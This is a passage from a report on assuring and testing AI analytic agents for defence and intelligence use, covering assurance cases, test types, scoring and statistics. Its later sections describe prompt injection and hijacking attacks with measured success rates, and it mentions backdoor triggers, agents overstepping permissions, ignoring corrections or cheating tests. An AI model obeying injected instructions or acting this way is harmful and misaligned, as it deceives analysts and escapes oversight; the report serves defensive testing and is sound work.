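The team then lists the ways the system could cause harm. JSP 936 makes this hazard analysis compulsory and requires teams to report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the wider system. An analytic agent mostly causes harm through other people's decisions, for instance when a minister acts on a judgement that the reports don't support. Analysts should help write the list, because an engineer may not know that an empty result from a rail database is dangerous.

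For each hazard, the team claims that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it must define "acceptable". MOD allows a comparison with whatever the AI replaces, so the team could argue that the agent misattributes sources no more often than analysts do. The office would first have to measure how often its analysts misattribute sources.

Finally, the team attaches the evidence and records its doubts. For example, if all the test questions drew on English-language reports, the team should state this in the case. The official can then exclude other languages from the approval or ask for more tests.

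### The York methods

The University of York publishes two guides that turn these steps into a detailed procedure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a reusable argument pattern, which the team fills in for its own system.

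One of their examples shows how to make a requirement testable. A self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it "in their correct position". The engineers translate that phrase into a limit that a tester can measure. The box that the image model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The full process is laborious. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, it produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence.

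AMLAS only partly fits the example agent. It concentrates on models that engineers train on labelled examples before use, mainly for classification. The agent runs on a supplier's language model, and the agency can't see the data and learning stages, which the supplier carries out. The agency can still use the requirements, verification and deployment stages. As Hawkins and colleagues advise, the agency should also account for automation bias before it credits a human reviewer with catching the model's mistakes.

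The other guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers a whole autonomous system. It splits the main claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe when it leaves that context. The team has to show that the system recognises the boundary and follows a minimum-risk strategy beyond it. If someone asks the example agent about a third region, that strategy might be to stop and hand the question back to the analyst.

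SACE also marks points in the argument where the writer has to justify confidence separately, for instance by explaining why readers should believe the list of hazards is complete. Recorded doubts fit naturally there. But the guide covers only work done before deployment and doesn't address groups of systems that collaborate. It also assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", so a team can follow all eight of its stages and still have to decide how much risk to accept.

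### Hazards that agents add

The loop that lets an agent choose its own steps creates hazards that a classifier doesn't have. The table lists four, each with an example and a claim that would address it.

| Hazard | How it could arise with the example agent | Claim the case would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread goal | An analyst asks whether the 4th Brigade will move, and the agent looks only for a move by the entire brigade, ignoring a battalion that has left | On test questions whose meaning analysts have written down, the agent's search plan fits that meaning |
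| Excess permissions | The agent's account can edit a database that it only needs to read | The account can perform only the actions on an approved list |
| Errors passed between agents | A translation agent turns "may have left" into "left", and the drafting agent treats it as fact | Caveats in the original report survive each handover |
| Actions that cannot be undone | The agent sends a query to an allied service and so reveals what the agency is interested in | The agent cannot send anything outside the agency until a person approves it |

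*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026) gives a longer list for military agents, with six failures. An agent may interpret an order differently from the commander, acknowledge a correction but carry on much as before, or let its own evidence outweigh the commander's authority. It may take many small steps that together have an irreversible effect. Over a long operation, the commander's picture of what the agent is doing may go out of date. In a group, one compromised agent can set off defensive reactions in the others until the commander loses control of them all. The list omits excess permissions, so a team that relied on it alone would miss one of the easiest hazards to test for.

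Sahoo proposes a measure for each failure. To limit irreversible steps, for example, every action gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent pauses for a person's approval once its actions' scores add up to a set budget. If each request for satellite images scored 0.25 and the budget were 1, the example agent would pause after the fourth request. This would catch a series of requests that each look harmless. Another measure divides the change in the agent's behaviour after a correction by the change the commander wanted. The overall control score is the lowest of the six measures.

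This proposal has not been validated in the field. Sahoo illustrates it with an invented mission by eight surveillance drones and acknowledges that the measures need calibrating, as the scenario itself shows. When the commander tells the drones to disregard a false target, one of them moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo's formula divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6 and scores the drone's response to correction at 0.67. The dashboard raises an alert on that measure only below 0.6, so a drone that mostly ignored an order would not trigger it. The overall score falls far enough to restrict the drones only because a different measure, the gap between the agents' beliefs and the commander's, is 0.58. The list can help a team find hazards it has overlooked, but the thresholds are not ready to use.

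### A worked branch

Suppose the example agent's case includes the claim that no assessment reaches a customer with an invented source. The team first has to define an invented source, which here means a citation to a report that doesn't exist or one that credits a real report with something it doesn't contain. Software can catch a made-up report by looking it up, but judging whether a paraphrase is faithful usually takes a human reader.

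| Sub-claim | Test that would support it | Result that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval: searches return only reports from the archive, and a log keeps each one exactly as the agent received it | Compare the logged reports from past runs with the archive's copies, and search for report numbers that don't exist | A logged report differs from the archive's copy or has no counterpart there |
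| Citation check: software blocks any draft that cites a report missing from the log or misquotes one in it | Insert false report numbers and altered quotations into drafts | One of these drafts gets through |
| Permissions: the agent cannot send a draft to a customer, change the log or switch off the check | Attempt each action from the agent's own account | Any attempt succeeds |
| Human review: an analyst compares each cited passage with the sentence it supports and stops the draft if they don't match | Plant false paraphrases in reviewers' ordinary work | Reviewers miss more than the case allows |

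The argument has to show how these sub-claims cover both kinds of invention. The citation check stops made-up reports, provided the log is accurate and the agent cannot bypass the check. Only the human reviewer stops a false paraphrase.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 drafts cite a report that doesn't exist, and another 20 misstate a real one. The software blocks the 30. Reviewers who open every citation catch 18 of the 20, so two bad drafts reach customers. If the reviewers start approving drafts without opening the citations, all 20 get through. The human-review sub-claim then fails, and so does the main claim, even though retrieval, the citation check and permissions still pass every test.

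The permissions result is especially easy to misread here as evidence of review. The agent still can't send anything and a person releases each draft, so the office's records show 100% human approval. To support the review sub-claim, the team needs results from planted errors and records of which passages reviewers opened.

Even the careful reviewers let two bad drafts through, which refutes a claim about "no assessment". No finite test could prove such a claim. The team should agree with the approving official on a tolerable rate of bad drafts getting through. If the limit is one in 1,000, two is too many, and the team has to change the design. It could make the agent place the exact source passage beside every paraphrase. The software could then verify the passage, and the reviewer would only have to compare the two texts.

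The branch also has gaps that belong in the list of doubts. A forged report that an adversary has slipped into the archive would pass the citation check because it exists, and a reviewer would find that it matches the draft. The retrieval test and the citation check rely on the same log, so a fault in the log could make both unreliable. The 4th Brigade draft described earlier would also pass, because it invents no source. A case with only this branch would therefore clear a badly wrong draft, so each hazard needs its own branch.

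Some of this evidence goes out of date when the system changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, fairly stable evidence and managed change, and that agents challenge all three assumptions. It recommends tracking the events that invalidate evidence. If the agency replaces the example agent's model, the permissions test should still hold, provided the account and its controls stay the same. The agency has to run the review test again, because the new model may write false paraphrases that are harder to spot. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* is stricter and carries no evidence over from one deployment to another. That is safer, but harder for a department that wants to adopt new models within 30 days of release.

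### When the buyer cannot inspect the model

An agency that buys its model may never see the training data or the model's inner workings, so how much it can argue depends on the kind of claim. It can test the software around the model without the supplier's help, because it controls the archive, the log, the permissions and the citation check. To test the model's behaviour, it needs to run the model but not see inside it.

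Claims about the model's origins are much harder to support. If the supplier says nobody tampered with the training data, the agency can rely only on the supplier's word and whatever the contract lets it verify. Good test results don't rule out tampering, because a tampered model could behave well until it meets a trigger phrase that no tester tried. The agency should therefore design the system so that the assurance case depends as little as possible on such claims. None of the sub-claims in the worked branch depends on knowing how the model was trained.

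The most detailed proposal for assuring AI from outside suppliers comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) draws on 28 interviews and a workshop with industry. It proposes that the supplier and the agency together complete a "system card", which serves as the assurance case. The card covers the mission and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for later review. If the agency has no relationship with the supplier, it has to collect all the evidence itself.

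Powell and Oswald prefer a card to a full argument chart, partly because charts are hard to write and read, and suppliers may not adopt them. But existing cards often mix claims with evidence, and one government interviewee complained that people can "just write down an opinion". To prevent this, Powell and Oswald propose guidance on acceptable evidence and having the card assessed by different people from those who complete it. A card still doesn't show how a piece of evidence supports a claim, so an agency would do well to attach a full branch of the argument chart for each of its most serious hazards.

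The contract matters as much as the card. Powell and Oswald suggest clauses that allow audits and spot checks, if necessary by an independent party who examines the supplier's intellectual property in a protected setting. Other clauses would require records of where data came from, reports of faults, and time-stamped copies of the system. If the supplier updated the example agent's model the day after a bad draft, investigators could not reproduce the error without such a copy. Powell and Oswald leave open whether a supplier's refusal to reveal the source of its training data should count as a red flag. They also recommend trials on real systems, so the framework was still untested when it appeared.

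MOD puts more of the burden on suppliers. A supplier that builds on third-party software must give compelling arguments that this has not undermined confidence in the result. MOD teams may have to fill gaps in the evidence themselves, and they must not adopt the AI if too much uncertainty remains. The directive's cover note softens this by calling much of the text an "aiming point", and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

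The UK Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* gives teams templates and checklists for this work. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the handbook, describes short model cards that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and system cards that cover the wider system. For the example agent, the model card might report how well the language model summarises text, while the system card would add the archive, the permissions, the citation check and the reviewers. A process map sets out the evidence teams need and where to escalate problems. The handbook treats assurance as a continuing cycle. Its material on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

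Outside specialists could sometimes examine what the buyer can't, and RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for secure arrangements to let them do so. But an agency may struggle to hire them. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, report that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

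### The risk of writing to persuade

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. The York guides define a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". A writer with that aim will look for evidence of safety, and can find plenty by choosing easy test questions or leaving out an awkward hazard.

Criticism of assurance cases predates AI agents. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists published criticisms, including confirmation bias, a lack of guidance on constructing effective arguments, and a failure to capture confidence and uncertainty. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports a "notable absence" of quality-assurance measures in the security-case literature it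 reviewed. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can easily become a rubber stamp that gives false confidence.

The most familiar remedy is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in the fielding date reads the case and looks for flaws. Powell and Oswald note that internal assessors may judge their own work too favourably, although their interviewees generally did not regard independent oversight bodies as integral to assurance. They also found that agencies lack people with the skills to review a case. Software may eventually save reviewers some time. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes a method for using a language model to review assurance cases against formal rules, but concludes that people need to stay involved.

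Authors can also record the evidence against each claim in a column beside the evidence for it. In the worked branch, that column would include the two false paraphrases that careful reviewers missed and the possibility of a forged report in the archive. If the column is empty, the reader has good reason to distrust the case. An author could still fill it with trivial objections, so the challenger should be free to add to it.

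The simplest safeguard is to write claims that a test could refute. "Reviewers catch at least 95% of planted false paraphrases" is such a claim, because it would be false if they caught only 18 out of 20. Almost any result would be consistent with a vague claim like "The agent uses sources responsibly". The team has to set the figure before it runs the test, because otherwise it could lower the figure to fit the result.

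Precise claims do not help with a hazard the author left out, because there is no claim about it to test. The challenger should therefore write a separate list of hazards before reading the author's, then compare the two.

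## Testing the model, the system and the mission

An assurance case needs test results, and each kind of test finds only some of an agent's faults. Testing the language model alone won't reveal that the archive's search tool sometimes times out, and testing the whole system in a laboratory won't reveal that analysts stop opening its citations after a week. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing into four kinds, which cover the model, the system around it, the people who use it and the mission, and it announced a framework for each in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024).

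### Four kinds of testing

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines four kinds of testing. Model testing evaluates and documents an AI model and its data. Systems-integration testing covers the model's reliability, functionality, compatibility and security inside a larger system. Human-systems integration testing measures how well the system helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. In operational testing, the system performs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

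| Kind of testing | What testers might do with the example agent | A fault they could find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Have the language model condense 2,000 reports, then compare its notes with the originals | It often drops the word "reportedly" from translated reports |
| Systems integration | Run the agent on a copy of the archive and interrupt the connection | After a timeout the search tool returns an empty list, and the agent notes that no reports exist |
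| Human-systems integration | Watch analysts review drafts that contain planted errors | Each citation takes 40 seconds to open, so reviewers open one in five |
| Operational | Have an analytic team use the agent for three weeks of realistic work while another team plants false reports | On fast-moving questions, good drafts arrive after the customer has decided |

Separate tests of the search tool and the model would miss the timeout fault. The tool returns an empty list after a timeout, as its designers intended, and the model correctly reads an empty list as no results. The fault appears only when engineers connect the two. Similarly, a team could run the agent thousands of times without learning how long a citation takes to open, because no analyst is present in those runs.

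Operational testing comes closest to real use, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. It takes up analysts' time, so it might cover only 40 questions. If the model drops an important caveat in 2% of drafts, there is a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that none of the 40 drafts will show the fault. Testers can run model tests thousands of times, and when one fails they know which component caused the failure.

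Teams usually start with the tests that take the least effort, but they should also use the results of later tests to improve the earlier ones. If analysts find during the operational test that the agent's drafts arrive late, engineers can write an integration test that measures how long the agent takes when the network is busy. They can then repeat that test whenever the model changes, without assembling the analysts again.

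Government-supplied tools help most with the first kind of test. Products from CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme cover model testing and the reproducibility of results. A team will probably have to build more of the other three kinds itself, because they depend on its own databases, analysts and customers.

### What the guidebooks and the manual require

In 2025 the department published two advisory guidebooks on developmental testing. It also has a manual on operational testing, which the programmes it covers must follow. None of the three was written for an agent like the example.

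The first, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), explains why testers can no longer try every case. A model's outputs are hard to predict, and a small change in the input can change them a great deal. Models can also be opaque, and their behaviour depends in complex ways on their training data. Engineers also keep changing the system.

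The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start and confirming that each requirement can feasibly be tested. It also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property. These suit some parts of an agent much better than others. Engineers may be able to prove that the example agent's account cannot write to a database, but they can't prove that a paraphrase will be faithful. The guidebook treats AI that follows human-written rules as "just software" and applies standard software tests to it. By that reasoning, a team can test the agent's permissions and citation check in the usual way and save its newer methods for the model. The department left the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, for later releases.

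The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It has more on systems that choose their own actions, but only those that act physically, on the ground or in water, air or space. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", such as the example agent.

Several of the guidebook's methods would still work. In boundary testing, testers look for the conditions under which performance breaks down, for instance by using older reports or worse translations until the drafts fail. In failure-path testing, they follow what the system does after something goes wrong. Runtime assurance adds a separate monitor that can intervene while the system is running. The department acknowledges in the guidebook that its measures for teams that combine people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature.

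The binding document on operational tests of AI-enabled systems is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), but paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI until the procedures for testing it mature. The manual therefore doesn't bind the example agent's team, although it would probably cover an image classifier that the agent used as a tool. The manual also tells planners to account for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a problem with the generative models it excludes.

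The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included it and showed no changes since 9 December 2024. (DoW stands for Department of War, the department's other name.) The test methods that NSPM-11 required by 3 October could replace or supplement the manual, so a team should check the list again before planning a test.

The manual is a useful checklist even for a system it excludes. It separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one and tune it with another. They share a third with the testers, so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. This set shares no examples with the other three, resembles real operations, allows for erroneous inputs and includes new kinds of case. The example agent's 400 test questions should be an independent test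 set of this kind. If engineers adjusted the agent's instructions until it answered those questions well, its score would be weak evidence of how well it would answer the questions analysts ask next.

Other requirements carry over easily. Testers must evaluate the model together with the components and people around it. They must measure how often the system performs tasks that nobody intended, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also consider whether compressing a model to fit different hardware changes how it behaves. If a team tests the example agent on a large server and then fields a compressed copy in a deployed headquarters, it can't assume that the results still apply.

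Programme managers are required to give testers access to the model's training data and technical specifications, which would be very hard to do with a commercial language model.

### Mystic Depot, the harness the government wanted

An evaluation harness is software that runs different AI systems through the same tasks and scores them the same way. For each question, a harness for the example agent would load the same copy of the archive, start the agent, record every step, score the draft and reset the databases. It could then repeat this with another company's agent or a newer model.

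In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and ODNI asked industry for such a harness, under the name Mystic Depot. DIU is the department's Silicon Valley office for bringing in commercial technology, and ODNI oversees the US intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the two planned to use the harness across many programmes. They also wanted benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with agreed scoring.

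The benchmarks had to cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, and the harness had to run in classified clouds and on networks with no outside connection. An agent that handles news articles well may do worse with classified reports, whose formats and code words it has rarely or never encountered. Testers can't measure that difference if their only harness runs on the open internet.

The harness also had to simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". With the example agent, testers could cut the link to the rail database at the same point in every run and see whether the agent tried again, told the analyst about the missing data, or wrote as though no trains had moved. Repeating the same outage would also let them compare two agents fairly.

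Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes DIU's requirement to find out whether teams of people and AI get better results "than either humans or AI alone". An office might be satisfied if analysts using the example agent produced acceptable drafts 86% of the time, but less so if the agent alone did so 88% of the time.

ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks had to resist gaming, set baselines with open models and distinguish different levels of performance. An open model is a useful baseline because an agency can keep a copy and rerun it years later. If the model's score has changed, something in the test has changed. A benchmark can't help an agency choose between products if they all score 98%.

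According to Peck, DIU also wanted no systematic advantage for any vendor or type of system. This is harder to achieve with agents than with models. If the harness supplies its own loop and tools, every company's model runs inside the same government software, and a model trained on a different tool format may look worse than it is. If each company brings its own software, the harness tests the product the agency would buy, but testers can't tell whether a good score comes from the model or from the software around it. An agency buying a finished product needs to test it with the company's software, while one that plans to swap models in its own system needs to test them all in the same software. A harness for many programmes would have to support both.

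Companies had less than two weeks, until 24 March, to respond. DIU appears not to have announced a winner or published any results since, although it could have awarded a contract quietly. Programmes therefore shouldn't rely on Mystic Depot. A team can build its own modest harness from a frozen copy of the archive, a fixed set of questions, complete logs and a script that resets the databases.

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, opened a civilian platform for voluntary testing of AI models. It tests them on data their developers haven't seen, in an environment closed to those developers. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more tasks, but these three test models rather than agents, so the platform is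 no substitute for testing defence and intelligence agents.

NIST's draft framework is more relevant to a team designing its own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's objectives. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

### What to score in an agent

Counting right and wrong labels is often enough to test a classifier, but testing an agent requires at least five kinds of measurement. The table gives invented results for the example agent on its 400 test questions and on 50 extra questions that the archive doesn't contain enough information to answer.

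| What to score | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Drafts that senior analysts accept after light editing | 352 of 400 (88%) |
| Path | Accepted drafts whose logs show every search the question needed | 317 of 352 (90%) |
| Actions attempted | Runs in which the agent tried something outside its permissions | 6 of 400, all blocked |
| Cost | Computing charge and time per run | $4 and 12 minutes |
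| Stopping and asking | Unanswerable questions on which it stopped or asked for help | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| | Ordinary questions on which it stopped needlessly | 12 of 400 (3%) |

Senior analysts should judge each draft against what the archive contained at the time, because an analyst can weigh the evidence well and still be surprised by what happens. Outcomes become useful over many drafts. The US scale defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so if the agent used that term for 60 events, between 3 and 12 of them should have happened. If 18 did, the agent is probably too confident, even if each draft looked reasonable by itself.

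The 48 runs without an accepted draft also need sorting. In this example the agent refused 8 questions, stopped needlessly on 12 and wrote 28 poor drafts. The refusals and needless stops take up some of an analyst's time, whereas a poor draft could mislead a minister.

**Path.** In 35 of the 352 accepted drafts, the agent skipped a search that the question needed. For example, it may have concluded correctly that a brigade would stay put without checking images of the railway yard, but skipping that check another time could cause it to miss a brigade that is moving. Only 317 of the 400 runs (79%) produced an accepted draft without skipping a needed search. That figure is probably a better guide to future performance than the 88% of runs that produced an accepted draft.

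Testers should list the checks that any sound answer needs and look for them in the log of the agent's actions. They shouldn't insist on one exact sequence of steps, since two good analysts would search in different orders. The log should come from the software that runs the tools, because the agent's own summary of what it did is also generated text and could be wrong.

**Actions attempted.** The six blocked attempts did no harm, so a team that recorded only damage would miss them. They matter because they might succeed in another office that gives the same agent wider permissions. Testers should read all six logs, because an agent that tried to correct a misspelt place name in a shared database poses a different problem from one that was following instructions in a planted document.

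At $4 a run, 400 runs cost $1,600, or about $4.55 for each accepted draft. The reviewer's time will usually cost far more. If a background paper takes three hours to write by hand, the agent saves time when its draft takes 45 minutes to check, but not when checking also takes three hours. Testers should also report the limits they set on steps and spending, because scores are hard to compare if one agent had a larger budget. An agent that can take three times as many steps may well score higher.

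**Stopping and asking.** Measuring whether an agent stops and asks for help when it should takes more than one number, because an agent that asked for help with every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones and be useless. The example agent rarely stops without reason, but it wrote drafts for 15 of the 50 questions it could not properly answer. Those 15 drafts are a serious problem for an intelligence agency, and ordinary test questions would not have revealed it because they all have answers.

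### From single steps to whole runs

Small error rates added up over the example agent's six steps, and they add up further over longer runs. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes all 50 without error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Errors in real agents are rarely independent. With a 1% error rate, 100 runs of 50 steps contain about 50 errors. If each error falls in a different run, only half the runs are error-free. If the errors come in clusters of five, because one bad search leads to several bad notes, they affect only 10 runs and the other 90 are error-free. The step score is 99% in both cases, so testers can't calculate the success rate of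 whole runs from it alone.

The same problem arises when an office relies on an agent repeatedly. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run, independently of the others, it will succeed on all eight of eight runs only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A supplier could instead report the chance that at least one of the eight runs succeeds, which is almost 100%. That figure is useful when software can recognise the right answer, as when a program must pass a set of tests, but it is of little use to an analyst who has eight conflicting drafts and no quick way to tell which is sound.

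Two quite different agents can also have the same 90% average. One fails unpredictably on a tenth of its attempts at any question, while the other always succeeds on nine questions out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Testers can tell them apart by running each question several times. The second agent is easier to manage if its failures have something in common, such as reports in a particular language, because the approving official can set operating limits that exclude those questions. Running the first agent twice and comparing the drafts may expose many of its errors.

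### What a clean record proves

Serious errors are rare, so a test may not produce any. If a team completes 300 independent runs without a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 1%. At a rate of 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious errors in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰), and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. When no run has a serious error, dividing three by the number of runs gives the approximate 95% upper bound.

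| Independent runs with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Serious errors a year at that rate, if the office produces 5,000 drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 475 |
| 100 | 3% | About 150 |
| 300 | 1% | About 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 5 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but an official who approves the agent after 300 clean runs should be prepared for up to about 50 serious errors a year.

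In the worked branch of the assurance case, the example limit was one draft in 1,000 with an invented source. Showing by direct testing that a system meets this limit would take about 3,000 runs without a bad draft, or about 4,700 in total if there was one. Few offices could spare analysts to read that many drafts.

A team can estimate how often false paraphrases get past review with less testing if it tests the agent and the reviewers separately. If 2% of drafts contain a false paraphrase and reviewers miss 5% of those, one draft in 1,000 gets through with an error (0.02 × 0.05). Testers can estimate the agent's error rate from a few hundred drafts, though with some uncertainty. They can measure the reviewers' miss rate by planting false paraphrases instead of waiting for real ones. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the agent's own.

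### Why similar runs count for less

All the bounds in the table assume independent runs. Testers often break this assumption by running a few questions many times, because writing new ones is much harder. Three hundred runs might consist of 30 questions with 10 runs each. If the agent handles a question in nearly the same way every time, the last nine runs of each question add almost no evidence, and the team has in effect tested about 30 cases. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

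The true figure usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per question and ρ measures how strongly the results of two runs on the same question agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 10 runs per question and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs (300 ÷ 5.5), and the upper bound is roughly 5%. A test with no errors can't be used to estimate ρ, so the team has to estimate it from a more common kind of failure, such as poor drafts, or assume a cautious value.

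Different questions can overlap too. Thirty questions about one foreign army all depend on the same unit names and the same few sources. If the agent happens to get the 4th Brigade's new name right, it may do well on all thirty and then fail on questions about another army that has renamed its units. A team with time for 300 runs will usually learn more about the error rate from 300 varied questions than from 30 questions run ten times each. It can repeat a small sample to check the agent's consistency.

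More runs cannot make up for a condition missing from the test. If none of the questions involves a forged report, 3,000 runs without a failure give no upper bound on how often forgeries fool the agent. The next steps in testing address that gap by adding hostile inputs and checking for agents that cheat on the test.

Chance also complicates the choice between two models. In the earlier example, a new model raised the number of acceptable drafts from 352 to 364 out of 400. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in six. On the 50 questions with contradictory reports, the number of acceptable drafts fell from 45 to 37. Equally good models would differ by at least that much only about one time in 25. The evidence that the new model is better overall is therefore weaker than the evidence that it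 is worse on questions with contradictory reports.

But a team that compares the models on 25 types of question should expect one gap of that size by chance. The team should write more questions with contradictory reports and run both models on them before rejecting the new model. Comparing the models question by question, instead of only by their totals, would also remove some of the noise.

### What a time horizon leaves out

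In 2025 METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, now the best-known measure of how much an agent can do. METR gives models tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

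A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be very far apart. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Newer models have longer horizons, but this example shows how the same model can be described as able to do five-hour tasks, which makes a much better headline, or half-hour tasks with one failure in five.

Even 80% is too low for most intelligence work. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time completes eight independent tasks without a failure only 17% of the time. Extending the same curve to 95% would give Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes. That estimate is unreliable because it depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and METR did not design its tasks to measure very high reliability. An agency that needs to know how often an agent fails on easy questions has to test it on many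 of them.

The tasks also differ from intelligence work. They come mostly from software engineering and related fields, where a program can often check the answer. With an intelligence question, it may be months before anyone can check the answer, and adversaries may have tampered with the sources. A long horizon is a reason to try a model, but it doesn't show that the example agent is fit to draft assessments.

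The method is more useful than the headline figure. An agency could have analysts estimate how long each test question would take by hand, then group the agent's reported results by those estimates.

| Time an analyst would need | Test questions | Acceptable drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to two hours | 200 | 194 (97%) |
| About half a day | 150 | 129 (86%) |
| About two days | 50 | 29 (58%) |
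| All | 400 | 352 (88%) |

The overall score of 88% depends on the mix of questions. In an office that mostly asked two-day questions, the agent would fail about four times in ten. Analysts will be tempted to use it for those questions because that is where it would save the most work. The approving official could limit the agent to questions that take up to half a day, and ask for a larger test on the long ones before extending its use.

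## Testing with hostile inputs, and checking that the tests are valid

The example agent scored 88% on an archive that nobody had tampered with. In real use, some of what it reads will come from people who want its drafts to be wrong, so testers also need to attack it. They then need to check that their scores are valid, because an agent can do well on a test for reasons that won't help an analyst. The tests can also cause harm. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reached outsiders' real systems.

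### How an opponent can reach the agent

An opponent who writes some of what the agent reads can attack it in two ways. One is prompt injection, which puts an instruction to the agent in the text. For example, a web page about a regional election could contain a line telling any AI system to ignore reports about railways. The other is a planted falsehood, which is an ordinary-looking report containing a false claim but no instruction. It might say that the 4th Brigade's soldiers have gone home on leave.

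Injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and outside material in a single input, with no reliable way to separate them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, describes this as a new form of an old computer security problem. A filter may catch an instruction injected into a news story because it looks out of place, but a planted falsehood is harder to catch because it looks like the reports the agent is meant to read. Analysts guard against deception by asking who the source is, how the source could know, and whether anyone independent agrees, but the agent's condensed notes can leave out those details.

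### How often hijacking succeeds

CAISI measured hijacking with AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a user's legitimate task encounters data containing an attacker's instruction. It counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. CAISI tested agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

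The strongest attack already in the suite succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A supplier that reported only the 11% figure would have badly understated the risk, even though the figure was accurate.

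Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Across five attack tasks, CAISI found an average success rate of 57% on a single try and 80% when it allowed 25 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of working, the rate after 25 tries would have been close to 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and CAISI recommends reporting each one separately because an average doesn't show which kinds succeed.

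Public competitions have since tested many more models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and repeatedly with each of the 22 models. Attempts to breach confidentiality succeeded 29.8% of the time when the instruction was in material the agent read, but only 7.8% of the time when the attacker addressed the agent directly. An AI agent used in intelligence work mostly faces the first kind of attack, because outsiders can write material that it reads but can't log in to address it directly.

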